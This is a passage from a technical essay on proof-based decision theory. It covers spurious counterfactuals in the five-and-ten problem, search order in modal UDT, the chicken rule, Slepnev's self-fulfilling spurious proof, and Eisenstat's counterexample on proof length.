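If both first guesses are 10, the agent takes the 10. "Take 5" could prevent this only by dominating "take 10", which would require its true payoff of 5 to be greater than a guess of 10.

If the first guesses are 5 for "take 5" and 0 for "take 10", the agent takes the 5. The true payoff and the first guess for "take 5" both exceed 0, the first guess for "take 10", so "take 5" dominates "take 10". This is the agent from the nine-line derivation, and the theorem gives the same answer directly.

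If both first guesses are 0, the numbering decides. The true payoff of "take 5" beats 0, so "take 5" dominates "take 10" if its first guess also beats the other first guess. They are equal, and ties go to the higher-numbered action:

| First guess for "take 5" | First guess for "take 10" | Higher-numbered action | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | either | take 10 |
| 5 | 0 | either | take 5 |
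| 0 | 0 | take 10 | take 10 |
| 0 | 0 | take 5 | take 5 |

The tie-breaking rule was meant only to choose between equally good actions. These two actions are not equally good, but their first guesses are equal, so the rule decides which one the agent takes in row 0. The other action then keeps its stored payoff of 0 in every later row.

This case helps answer a later objection from a forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, which argues that the usual proof that the agent takes the 5 faces a dilemma. If the agent accepts any proof that favours one action, the proof needs the same special assumption as the marked steps in the nine-line derivation. If the designer built the agent to look only for the statement "taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0", the Löb argument works, but the agent could never have taken the 10 anyway, so its failure is not very interesting.

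Benson-Tilsen's agent with two first guesses of 0 avoids both problems. It has access to its own search order, because it queries an oracle in a fixed sequence. Its designer also didn't build it to take the 5, since it uses the same list for both actions and would take the 10 if the actions were numbered the other way. A programmer who wrote a loop counting up from 0 would produce this agent by accident. The objection is still a good one for an agent that searches through actual proofs.

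### Starting from the best payoff

The designer knows the actions and the possible payoffs, but not which action leads to which payoff. By Benson-Tilsen's corollary, the only way to guarantee the highest available payoff in every world of this kind is to start every list with the best possible payoff.

This works because, if every first guess is the maximum, the agent can settle on an action only if that action's true payoff is at least as high as every remaining guess. When it settles, it has either found an action that pays the maximum or checked every action and learned their true payoffs.

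If the payoffs have no maximum, no list can start with the best one, so Benson-Tilsen starts each list with the symbol ∞ and treats it as larger than any number. No action yields ∞, so PA can prove that an action yields ∞ only if it proves that the agent won't take that action. The agent would then take an action with ∞ stored, which contradicts the proof. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the chicken rule, and a later theorem reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider class of agents.

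The proof that nothing else works considers the action with the lowest first guess and supposes that this guess is below some possible payoff, y. If another action has a true payoff of y, it dominates the action with the lowest guess, so the agent will never take the lowest-guess action. But that action's true payoff might be larger than y, in which case the agent misses the best action.

The last step assumes that there is always a larger payoff to miss. If y is the maximum, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the other action, so the corollary as stated has a small exception when there are only finitely many payoffs. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the first guesses are 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 in row 0. If action 1 truly pays 10, the agent keeps taking it and gets the maximum. If it pays 0 or 5, the agent takes action 2 in row 1, because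 the guess of 5 is higher than 0 and the numbering breaks a tie at 5 in favor of action 2. From row 2 on, the agent compares the two true payoffs. It gets the best available payoff in every case.

The exception allows only the highest-numbered action to start from the second-best payoff. If action 1 started from 5 and action 2 from 10, the agent would take action 2 even when action 2 pays 5 and action 1 pays 10, because it would break the tie at 5 in favor of action 2. Designers would have little reason to use the exception, and starting every list from the top is the only rule that works regardless of the numbering.

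### When the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent

The guarantee for best-first search relies on PA being able to prove the outcome of each action. Fallenstein suggested a simple problem in which it can't, where action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if it isn't. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so the agent should take action 1. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that action 1 wins.

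Modal UDT searches for a winning action first and then for a losing one. In a level table, PA is inconsistent only in row 0, so action 2 wins there and action 1 wins in every later row. If the designer lists action 1 first, the table looks like this:

| Row | Winning action | First provable statement | Action taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | action 1 → win | 1 | loses |
| 1 | 1 | action 2 → win | 2 | loses |
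| 2 | 1 | action 1 → lose | 1 | wins |
| 3 and later | 1 | action 2 → lose | 2 | loses |

In row 0 everything is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and loses. That rules out a proof of "action 1 → win" in every later row. "Action 2 → win" is true in row 0 because the agent doesn't take action 2 there, so it is provable in row 1, and the agent takes action 2. It loses again, so neither statement is provable in later rows.

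The agent therefore moves on to the losing statements. "Action 1 → lose" is true in rows 0 and 1, so the agent takes action 1 in row 2. It wins, which makes the statement false. The remaining statement, "action 2 → lose", has been true in every row so far. The agent takes action 2 in row 3 and loses, so the statement stays true. The agent takes action 2 in every later row *because* PA proves that action 2 loses.

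With action 2 listed first, the agent wins:

| Row | Winning action | First provable statement | Action taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | action 2 → win | 2 | wins |
| 1 | 1 | action 2 → win | 2 | loses |
| 2 and later | 1 | action 1 → win | 1 | wins |

The agent takes action 2 in rows 0 and 1, and its loss in row 1 rules out "action 2 → win". The statement "action 1 → win" is still true in both rows because the agent hadn't taken action 1. In row 2 the agent takes action 1 and wins, so the statement stays true from then on.

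In both tables, some search succeeds in every row, so the agent never reaches its default action. Changing the order of the actions turns a loss into a win, but changing the default would have no effect. The tables therefore don't support Fallenstein's description of this problem. Fallenstein said that modal UDT couldn't prove anything about what either action leads to, and so would take its default action, which might be the wrong one.

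The agent looks for statements about its own action, and that action depends on what PA can prove. With action 2 listed first, the agent takes action 1 only in rows where PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove "if the agent takes action 1, it wins" without proving that PA is consistent. This is easy to get wrong because PA can't prove that a program which simply returns 1 would win, as that would amount to proving that PA is consistent.

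### A version with a safe option

The same thing happens in a problem closer to five-and-ten. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent looks for a proof that action 1 yields 10, takes action 1 if it finds one, and otherwise takes action 2. It finds no proof, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

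PA also proves that taking action 1 would yield 0. The post argues that this is the wrong answer to "what would happen if the agent took action 1?", since PA is consistent and the payoff would be 10. The proof works backwards from the action to its cause. If the agent took action 1, its proof search must have succeeded, which could happen only if PA were inconsistent.

The post describes its agent as a simpler relative of modal UDT, because once the search for 10 has failed, action 2 is obviously the one to take. But the simplification also fixes the order of the search. The agent checks action 1 and never asks whether action 2 yields 10, which looks like a pointless question. For the full version of modal UDT, it matters when the agent asks it:

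| Row | With action 1 listed first | With action 2 listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes action 1, gets 0 | takes action 2, gets 5 |
| 1 and later | takes action 2, gets 5 | takes action 1, gets 10 |

If the agent searches for action 1 first, it takes action 1 in row 0, the only row where that action yields 0. "Action 1 yields 10" is then not provable in any later row. If the agent searches for action 2 first, the proof search for the pointless question succeeds in row 0, because everything is provable there, and the agent takes action 2. "Action 1 yields 10" is then still provable in row 1, so the agent takes action 1 there and gets 10.

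Changing the order also removes the strange theorem about action 1. PA now proves that action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5. It can't prove any other payoff for either action, because the agent takes each in some row.

In both problems, the agent does better if it takes the action that relies on PA's consistency only in rows where PA is consistent. The designer can arrange this by listing the other action first. This is not a general rule for ordering actions, because the designer must know in advance which action relies on PA's consistency. If the payoffs of actions 1 and 2 are swapped, the order that worked before fails. A fixed convention such as alphabetical order will therefore get one version right and the other wrong. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 gets both right in either order.

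## Accepting the first proof found

A provability oracle answers any question immediately, so the designer only has to choose the order of the questions. A program without an oracle has to search through proofs one at a time. It may find a proof about one action long before it finds a proof about another, and it eventually has to stop searching and act.

Slepnev's 2010 agent reads every proof up to a fixed length and then compares the results. An agent could instead act on the first proof it finds that recommends an action. Reading every proof makes the search order irrelevant, because the agent finds the same proofs in any order, but the result then depends on the length limit.

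Suppose the world program in the five-and-ten problem does a long calculation before it pays out the 10, so that the shortest genuine proof that taking the 10 yields 10 is a million symbols long. If the agent searches proofs of up to two million symbols, it finds that proof and takes the 10. With a limit of half a million, it may prove only that taking the 5 yields 5, and then it takes the 5.

Slepnev therefore complains in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the limit is a magic constant, which the world program doesn't supply. Two world programs can need very different limits even if each action yields the same utility in both. A huge limit is impractical because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, agents with time limits came first, and the oracle was mostly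 an attempt to get rid of the arbitrary limit.

An agent with neither a limit nor an oracle has to stop searching early, so its choice can depend on the order in which it finds proofs. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, in which a contrived proof system lists "taking one box yields 0" and "taking both yields 1,000" as its first theorems. After reading these, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. Both theorems are true, the first because the agent didn't take one box. Checking the proofs more carefully wouldn't help, because they contain no mistakes.

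### Can an opponent steer the search?

The question of whether someone could exploit this came up in 2012, in the comments on *Decision Theories*, a series of posts by Patrick LaVictoire, writing as orthonormal. The posts imagine a tournament between programs that can read each other's source code. LaVictoire worried that a rival who had seen an agent's code in advance could write a program that made the agent prove spurious counterfactuals about every move except those that suited the rival.

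LaVictoire pictured an agent that searches for proofs roughly as a chess program searches for moves, following promising lines first. The rival's code would contain a sentence that supplied the ingredients for its own proof, placed where the agent would find it early. Nesov, who seems to have been the other party in the exchange, couldn't see how this would work. He asked whether the sentence would sit in the program's comments, and how the search would reach it before the genuine proofs.

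Nesov suggested a simpler case, an agent that begins by checking any proof it receives. Even this agent seemed safe, because a misleading proof would have to describe what the agent does after reading it. The proof would therefore have to contain a description of itself, which would always make it too long. LaVictoire agreed that the idea was speculative and had no strong intuition about how to fool an agent that checks every proof up to a given length. Slepnev then found a way around the obstacle for Nesov's simpler agent, and Nesov conceded that LaVictoire had been right.

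### A valid proof that the 5 is best

Slepnev published the construction as *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, the searcher. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action:

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent(searcher()) == "take 5" else 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof validly shows, for some action a and payoff u,
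       "a yields u, and anything else yields at most u":
        return a
    choose in some other way

def searcher():
    go through all possible proofs
    return the first proof of X
```

X is the statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and anything else yields at most 5". Because X refers to the agent's response to `searcher()` rather than to the text of a particular proof, it avoids Nesov's problem with length. The definitions of X and the searcher refer to each other, using a standard technique for writing programs that contain their own source code.

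The second half of X looks plainly false, since the world program pays 10 for anything other than taking the 5. PA proves X anyway:

1. Suppose X is provable.
2. The searcher goes through all possible proofs, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
3. The agent checks the proof, which is valid, and takes the 5.
4. The world program pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because the agent didn't do anything else.
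5. All of this follows from the source code, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The searcher therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the 5. The agent never uses its method for choosing an action when it receives no valid proof, even if that method would flawlessly work out the best action.

In the discussion of the post, Nesov says the searcher is dangerous because it ignores genuine proofs and returns only the spurious one, and because the agent acts on whatever it returns. If the searcher also accepted a genuine proof that the 10 is best, step 2 would fail, because that proof might come first. The same construction works for any action, so whoever writes the searcher can choose what the agent does without giving it an invalid proof. Slepnev concluded that this type of agent cannot safely use just any source of valid proofs.

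The searcher is very slow because it goes through all proofs in order. Slepnev asked whether a faster one could write the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had tried this first and failed. A reader sketched a possible version but didn't work it out.

If a designer knew how long the spurious proof is, they could look for a limit that lets in the genuine proof and keeps out the spurious one. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches shows only that some limit is large enough for the self-fulfilling argument to work. Critch assumes a bound on how long a proof PA needs to check another proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a weaker bound and uses it instead. But Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of X might need, given a proof of "if X is provable, then X" with a certain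 number of symbols. Without explicit figures, a designer can't calculate a safe limit this way.

### The same mistake by accident

Slepnev's post shows how a designer might accidentally build something similar to a searcher that looks only for arguments in favour of taking the 5.

When the world program does a long calculation before paying out the 10, a genuine proof that the 10 is best has to deal with that calculation, so it is long. The spurious proof that the 5 is best can ignore the calculation, so it stays about the same length however long the calculation gets. If the designer adds a rule that seems harmless, telling the agent to start with the action whose proofs are likely to be shorter, the agent will start with the 5.

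If the agent considers one action at a time, Löb's theorem applies much as before. While the agent searches for proofs favouring the 5, any proof it accepts leads it to take the 5, so it cannot accept a rival proof first. PA can verify this from the agent's code, and therefore proves "if X is provable, then X". As long as the agent searches far enough before moving to the next action, it finds a proof that the 5 is best and takes it.

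An agent that goes through the actions one by one and acts on the first payoff it proves takes whichever action comes first, as the comparison of loop orders showed. Requiring a proof that the action is *best* doesn't fix this, because the agent makes that claim true by taking the action.

The agent can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. Slepnev considers a version in which the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10. The agent may again take the 5 because of the spurious proof, but now the 5 is the better choice. A designer who tested the agent only on this version would not notice the faulty reasoning.

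### Searching strictly by length

An agent that searches through proofs for all actions together, shortest first, is harder to analyse. LaVictoire asked whether a world program could force a particular spurious proof to come first in such a search, and Slepnev didn't know. The Löb argument works only if PA proves that the agent takes the 5 if X is provable. But an agent searching for several kinds of proof at once might find a different one earlier and do something else.

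A reader called gRR tried several times to write a malicious world program. The last version searches for a proof that the agent takes the 5, using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it finds one, it pays 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for anything else. Otherwise it pays 10 for taking the 10. The argument that the agent takes the 5 relies on the claim that if the 5 passes the test for being best, no other action can.

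Slepnev questioned that claim with a counterexample. Suppose the agent takes the 10 and gets 0. Then "taking the 10 yields 0, and anything else yields at most 0" is true. But "taking the 5 yields 1, and anything else yields less than 1" is also true, because the agent didn't take the 5 and 0 is less than 1. Nobody in the thread answered this.

The claim also fails in the case gRR wanted to establish. If the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, then "taking the 10 yields 5, and anything else yields at most 5" is also true, because the agent didn't take the 10.

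*Decision Theories* credits gRR with a proof that malicious code in the game can mislead an agent whose own proof search is good, but the argument in the thread doesn't prove this, though the conclusion may be true. Demski and Garrabrant also give no derivation for their claim that searching short proofs first fails in worlds that are hard to predict. The danger is plausible for searches ordered strictly by length, and I would not rely on such a search, but these sources don't establish when it fails.

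### Do genuine counterfactuals have shorter proofs?

The simple five-and-ten problem suggests a different use for proof length. The genuine theorems there follow from the world program in a line or two, whereas the proof of the spurious one needs Löb's theorem. Perhaps having a short proof makes a counterfactual genuine.

A reader's 2011 test for silly implications relied on this idea, and Slepnev objected that someone could alter the formal system to make chosen proofs longer. Two systems can prove the same theorems with proofs of very different lengths. For instance, if one system has a theorem as an extra axiom, the proof takes one line in that system and may take thousands in the other. The test could therefore give different answers about the same agent in the same world, depending on which system it used.

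The reader also suggested counting a counterfactual as genuine if its proof needs no information about the agent's code. The theorems in Newcomb's problem pass this test, but the reader suspected that some genuine counterfactuals would fail it. Slepnev pointed out that an agent doesn't receive the world program divided into itself and everything else. It has to find its own copies, and it can recognise a copy written in different code only by reasoning about both programs.

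Scott Garrabrant later proposed a more cautious version at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. Garrabrant conjectured that if "P implies Q" has a *much* shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q is what would have happened if P had been true. A large enough gap in proof length might survive small changes to the formal system. Garrabrant left "much shorter" undefined and offered the conjecture only as a sufficient condition, so a genuine counterfactual could still have a long proof. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but they had trouble finding a counterexample and started calling it the "trolljecture".

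### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat found one. It is the problem with a safe option from the discussion of action order, in which the payoff for action 1 depends on whether PA is consistent:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

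The agent takes action 2, and PA proves that action 1 yields 0, although the natural answer is 10. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. Together, these mean that PA proves the payoff is 10.
5. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
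6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
7. So the payoff is 0.

PA can't prove that action 1 yields anything other than 0, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency, in which case the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The implication that action 1 yields 0 has a short proof and its rival has none, so the difference between them is as large as the conjecture could require. The conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would have yielded 0, and even that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

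*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers the objection that it is unfair to compare a short proof with a missing one. It gives a version in which the agent reads only proofs up to length n, so that PA can prove both implications. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits needed to write n down. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, but only by working through the agent's computation, showing that it takes action 2, and concluding that anything follows from its taking action 1. That proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1, so the unintuitive answer, 0, has by far the shorter proof.

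Eisenstat answers the doubt that our intuitions about such a strange case are reliable by pointing to the backwards reasoning in step 2, from the action to the search that caused it. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events influence each other, we work out the effect of an intervention by first cutting the links between the chosen event and its causes. Nobody has a good equivalent for logical proofs. A short proof can run through the causes of an action as easily as through its effects, so we can tell little from its length about which kind of reasoning it uses. This seems to me a deeper problem than Slepnev's altered formal systems, because it arises in ordinary PA.

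*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by changing the starting assumptions to PA plus two axioms, that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These assumptions are contradictory, so they prove every statement, but some proofs are shorter than others. A payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the world program and the two axioms, while proving a payoff of 0 takes longer because it requires Gödel's theorem. The method turns the two proof lengths into a score between 0 and 1 that works somewhat like a probability, and here 10 scores much higher than 0. An update at the top of the post reports that this version also fails, because of another counterexample from Eisenstat.

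Work on the idea continued anyway with *Counterfactual Induction*, which builds proof length into a variant of logical induction so that questions about impossible situations at least have well-defined answers.

### Removing the fixed limit

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) uses proof length differently. The agent takes the first proofs it finds, then uses their length to decide how much further to search for signs of trouble:

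1. Search for theorems of the form "action a yields u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found so far. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that the agent does *not* take some action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

Step 2 is a limited form of the chicken rule. It prevents the agent from finding a spurious theorem first, provided that the genuine one's proof isn't too much longer. Suppose the agent stopped step 1 with a spurious theorem that taking the 10 yields 0. A proof includes the statement it proves, so L is probably at least the length of the world program. A search up to 10^L is then long enough to include the genuine proof that taking the 10 yields 10. The two theorems give different payoffs for the same action, so a slightly longer proof in PA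 shows that the agent doesn't take it. In step 2, the agent finds that proof and takes the 10, which can't happen if PA is sound.

The designer no longer has to guess how long the genuine proofs are. If the world program is 200 symbols long, step 2 covers proofs of up to about 10^200 symbols, so a calculation that stretches the genuine proof to a million symbols makes no difference. Nesov described the method as a combination of two earlier ideas. The first, trusting short proofs, fails when a rival proof is almost as short. The second, protecting the decision with a chicken rule up to a fixed length, requires the designer to know that length in advance. Slepnev's agent accepts the first argument it finds and then, in Nesov's words, will "actively defend it against any close competition".

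The guarantee assumes that PA is sound and that no spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. A short program can run for an enormous time, and if PA has no shortcut for proving its result, the genuine proof can be longer than 10^L. Replacing 10^L with a faster-growing function raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a malicious world program that makes the agent fail, but hadn't found one. The agent might also succeed with one world program and fail with another that always returns the same value. Slepnev accepted this because two programs that happen to return the same value needn't pose the same decision problem.

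A reader asked why step 2 needs such a long search and suggested L + 1 instead of 10^L. If a spurious proof works by first showing that the agent doesn't take the action, it already contains a shorter proof of that fact, and step 2 would find it. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice and said the faster-growing function was partly for reassurance and partly to make the agent easier to prove things about.

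The reader also asked whether spurious proofs of a different kind exist. Eisenstat's example comes close. In it, PA proves that action 1 yields 0, but no search, however long, would find a PA proof that the agent doesn't take action 1.

Removing the limit also removes the default action. Step 1 ends only when the agent has a payoff for every action, so if PA can't prove a payoff for one of them, the agent searches forever.

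## Stopping the agent from predicting its own choice

A spurious counterfactual depends on PA proving that the agent won't take some action, because PA can then prove any payoff for that action. The chicken rule prevents that proof. Before the agent considers any payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it won't take one of its actions, and if so, it takes that action at once. The proved statement would then be false, so if PA is sound, it never rules out any of the agent's actions.

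Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Nesov compared it to the standard proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. In that proof, a program runs the supposed predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

### The 2011 agent

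Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 for agents with limited searches. Later that year Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much cleaner result there. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the two ideas in three steps:

```
for each action a:                                   # step 1
    if PA proves "agent() ≠ a":
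        return a
for each action a:                                   # step 2
    find a payoff u such that
        PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u"
    if there is none, give up
return the action with the highest payoff found      # step 3
```

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that PA proves the genuine payoffs, which follow from the world program alone.

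The second lemma is that PA proves no other payoffs. Suppose it also proved that action 1 yields 42. The world program returns only one number, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent would then take action 1 in step 1, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the agent therefore gets past step 1, finds exactly one payoff for each action, and takes action 1.

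The agent in the nine-line derivation took the 5 because it first searched for a proof that taking the 10 yields 0. With the chicken rule in place, no such proof exists. Each action has only one provable payoff, so the agent can search for payoffs in any order.

The argument that the agent takes action 1 doesn't trigger the rule, because the rule applies only to proofs in PA. The argument assumes that PA is sound, so it belongs to a stronger system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and PA can't prove the second lemma. One reader thought the argument undermined itself, since it also proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, and a PA proof of that would trigger the rule.

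### The order of the checks

The designer still has to put the checks in step 1 in some order. If PA ruled out both actions, the agent would take whichever it checked first. This can happen only if PA is unsound, so the order makes no difference to what the agent really does in Newcomb's problem. It does show up in the level table:

| Row | Checks action 1 first | Checks action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
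| 0 | takes 1, gets 1,000,000 | takes 2, gets 1,000 |
| 1 | takes 2, gets 1,000 | takes 1, gets 1,000,000 |
| 2 and later | takes 1, gets 1,000,000 | takes 1, gets 1,000,000 |

Everything is provable in row 0, so the first check succeeds. In row 1, PA no longer rules out the action the agent took in row 0, but it still rules out the other one, so the agent takes that one. By row 2 the agent has taken each action once, so neither check succeeds and the agent goes on to compare payoffs.

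With more actions, the rule uses one row for each. Those rows don't describe reality if PA is sound, but they prevent PA from ruling out any action. They also determine which payoffs PA can prove, because PA can prove an action's payoff only if that payoff is correct in every row where the agent takes the action, including the row where the rule forces the agent to take it.

The two agents in the table behave alike, but proving what they do requires different systems. If the agent checks action 1 first, proving that it takes action 1 requires PA+2, which excludes rows 0 and 1. If it checks action 2 first, PA+1 is enough. Slepnev and a reader worked out the underlying facts in the comments: if PA rules out the first action on the checklist, PA is inconsistent, and if PA rules out the second, PA+1 is inconsistent. The order of the checks can therefore matter to another program that searches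 for proofs about the agent.

### Ignoring the ruled-out actions

It seems perverse for the agent to take an action because PA proves that it won't. Another commenter proposed dropping step 1 and having the agent choose the action with the highest payoff among those PA hasn't ruled out. Nesov answered that this would make the agent a fatalist. If PA proved that the agent takes a certain action, the agent would take it whatever the payoffs were.

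The proposal fails on the five-and-ten problem because the agent's default action determines its choice, regardless of the payoffs. In row 0, PA rules out both actions, so the agent needs a default, which the proposal didn't specify. If the default is to take the 5, PA still rules out taking the 10 in row 1, because the agent didn't take it in row 0. That leaves only the 5, and the same thing happens in every later row. If the default is to take the 10, the agent takes the 10 in every row.

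Nesov at first thought the chicken rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it guarantees that the consequences PA proves for every action are consistent. On reflection, Nesov found this less interesting. A designer could get the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that can't be analysed in PA. But that requires finding every copy of the agent in the world program, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

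### The rule inside best-first search

Modal UDT omits the rule in step 1, and Slepnev remarked in the comments on cousin_it's post about the modal version that he could no longer remember why the rule had been needed. Abram Demski replied there that the rule is still implicit. As in Soares and Fallenstein's argument, if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, then that action provably leads to the best outcome, so modal UDT takes it unless an action earlier in the list provably does the same. The 2011 agent needed the rule as a separate step because it looks for only one payoff per action.

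Because of the exception for earlier actions, Fallenstein's corrected guarantee is that modal UDT either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. LaVictoire concluded that a designer needs to eliminate only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals.

A similar guarantee holds for a search that starts from the worst outcome. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the worst outcome, so the search stops there. The agent either gets the worst outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Its search can also stop at a genuine proof of a low payoff, so avoiding spurious theorems is not enough to make it choose well.

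### Why an optimal agent has to play chicken

Benson-Tilsen's search-order theorem covers agents with a list of payoffs for each action. A later Benson-Tilsen theorem covers agents that use the same kind of information in any way, and shows that all the good ones follow the chicken rule.

Suppose an agent would refuse some action if PA proved that the agent doesn't take it. PA can prove this fact about the agent from its code, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take this action, then the agent doesn't take it". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the action. The agent therefore refuses it, however much utility it would have yielded.

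To make this precise, Benson-Tilsen restricts what the agent can ask. The agent has finitely many actions and an oracle that only answers whether PA proves that action a yields payoff u. The world is transparent, as before, so each action can produce only two patterns of answers. Either the oracle answers yes for the true payoff alone, or PA proves that the agent won't take the action and the oracle answers yes for every payoff. The agent can tell which by asking about two different payoffs.

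A *halting agent* is one that reaches a decision for every combination of these patterns, including combinations that never occur. A simple procedure finds its real action. The first step is to suppose that PA has ruled out every action and see which action the agent takes. The next is to give that action its true payoff and see what the agent does. This second step is repeated until the agent takes some action for the second time. The information then stops changing, and the repeated action is the real one.

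These steps are the rows of a level table. Here is an agent that plays chicken, in a world where the three actions pay 6, 8 and 10:

| Row | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | 1 |
| 1 | pays 6 | ruled out | ruled out | 2 |
| 2 | pays 6 | pays 8 | ruled out | 3 |
| 3 and later | pays 6 | pays 8 | pays 10 | 3 |

The earlier agent with first guesses of 9, 7 and 5 faced the same payoffs. It took action 2 again in row 2, so its calculation never used the true payoff of action 3.

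Any halting agent that repeats an action before trying them all has this weakness. There is then an untried action that PA has ruled out in every row, so its true payoff has had no effect on the agent. If the world is changed so that this action has the highest payoff, every row stays the same and the agent misses that payoff.

An agent that is optimal in every simple world, where the world program just looks up a payoff for the action taken, must therefore try each action once before repeating any. In each row where it tries a new action, it takes one that PA has ruled out, as the chicken rule requires. Once it has all the true payoffs, it must choose the action with the highest.

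Like the earlier corollary about first guesses, this argument assumes that payoffs have no upper limit. In modal UDT there is a highest payoff, and once the agent finds an action that yields it, the agent can safely ignore the other actions. Modal UDT can therefore still have spurious counterfactuals that are harmless.

The theorem leaves the designer some freedom over the order of the checks. The first action must be the same in every world, because the agent has no information about payoffs when PA has ruled out everything. The second can depend on the first action's payoff, the third on the payoffs of the first two, and so on. For example, the agent could check action 1, then check action 2 if action 1's payoff is less than 7 and action 3 otherwise. In a simple world, the order doesn't affect the agent's final payoff.

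An agent might perform optimally even if it would fail to halt for some combination of answers that never occurs. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover every such agent.

### A good action that looks bad

The chicken rule ensures that PA proves a consistent payoff for each action, but the payoff may not be the right one. Fallenstein showed this with a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent:

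- Action 2 always pays 5.
- Action 1 pays 10 if PA does not rule out action 1.
- Action 1 pays 0 if PA does rule it out.

If the agent really takes action 1, then PA hasn't ruled it out, assuming PA is sound. Action 1 therefore pays 10, and a program that returns 1 without searching for proofs gets it. Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5, whichever action the designer lists first:

| Row | Action 1 listed first | Action 2 listed first |
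|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes 1, gets 0 | takes 2, gets 5 |
| 1 | takes 2, gets 5 | takes 1, gets 0 |
| 2 and later | takes 2, gets 5 | takes 2, gets 5 |

If action 1 is listed first, the agent takes it in row 0, where PA rules out every action, and gets 0. "Action 1 yields 10" is then unprovable in every later row. If action 2 is listed first, the agent takes action 1 in row 1, because it hasn't taken that action before and PA therefore still rules it out. The payoff is again 0.

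No other search order would help, because PA has always ruled out action 1 in the first row where an agent takes it, so the action yields 0 there. The program that just returns 1 also gets 0 in row 0, but it doesn't search for proofs, so this doesn't affect what it does later. The 2011 agent fails in the same way as modal UDT, because its step 1 takes action 1 only when PA has ruled it out.

Eisenstat's problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a similar fault, but the designer can avoid it by listing action 2 first, because action 1 yields 0 only in row 0. In Fallenstein's problem, the bad payoff is in whichever row the agent first takes action 1. Even a stronger proof system helps only an agent that lists action 1 first.

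The backwards reasoning that Eisenstat identified also occurs here. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 because the agent takes action 1 only when PA has ruled it out. A commenter on an early version of Eisenstat's example offered a partial defence, that the agent could coherently think its own free choice would *cause* PA to be inconsistent. The commenter mostly didn't believe this, and it is hard to see why anyone would design an agent to reason that way.

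Someone can always construct a problem that punishes a particular agent, so Fallenstein considered whether this example matters. It is troubling because a designer who inspected the agent's theorems for gaps or contradictions would find none. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action and rules out neither action. By those theorems the agent chose correctly, because the payoff is 5 for the action it took and 0 for the other.

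### Deleting the rule

Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and leaves open whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

The rule never fires if PA is sound, but deleting it changes what PA can prove about the agent. Without the rule, an agent with first guesses of 5 for "take 5" and 0 for "take 10" would start taking the 5. It might also be unable to foresee this mistake. PA proves that the version without the rule takes the 5, but it can't prove that the version with the rule takes the 10, because the rule makes that version take the 5 in one of the first two rows. An agent that relies on PA could therefore lack the theorem it needs to justify keeping the rule.

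### Agents that use probabilities

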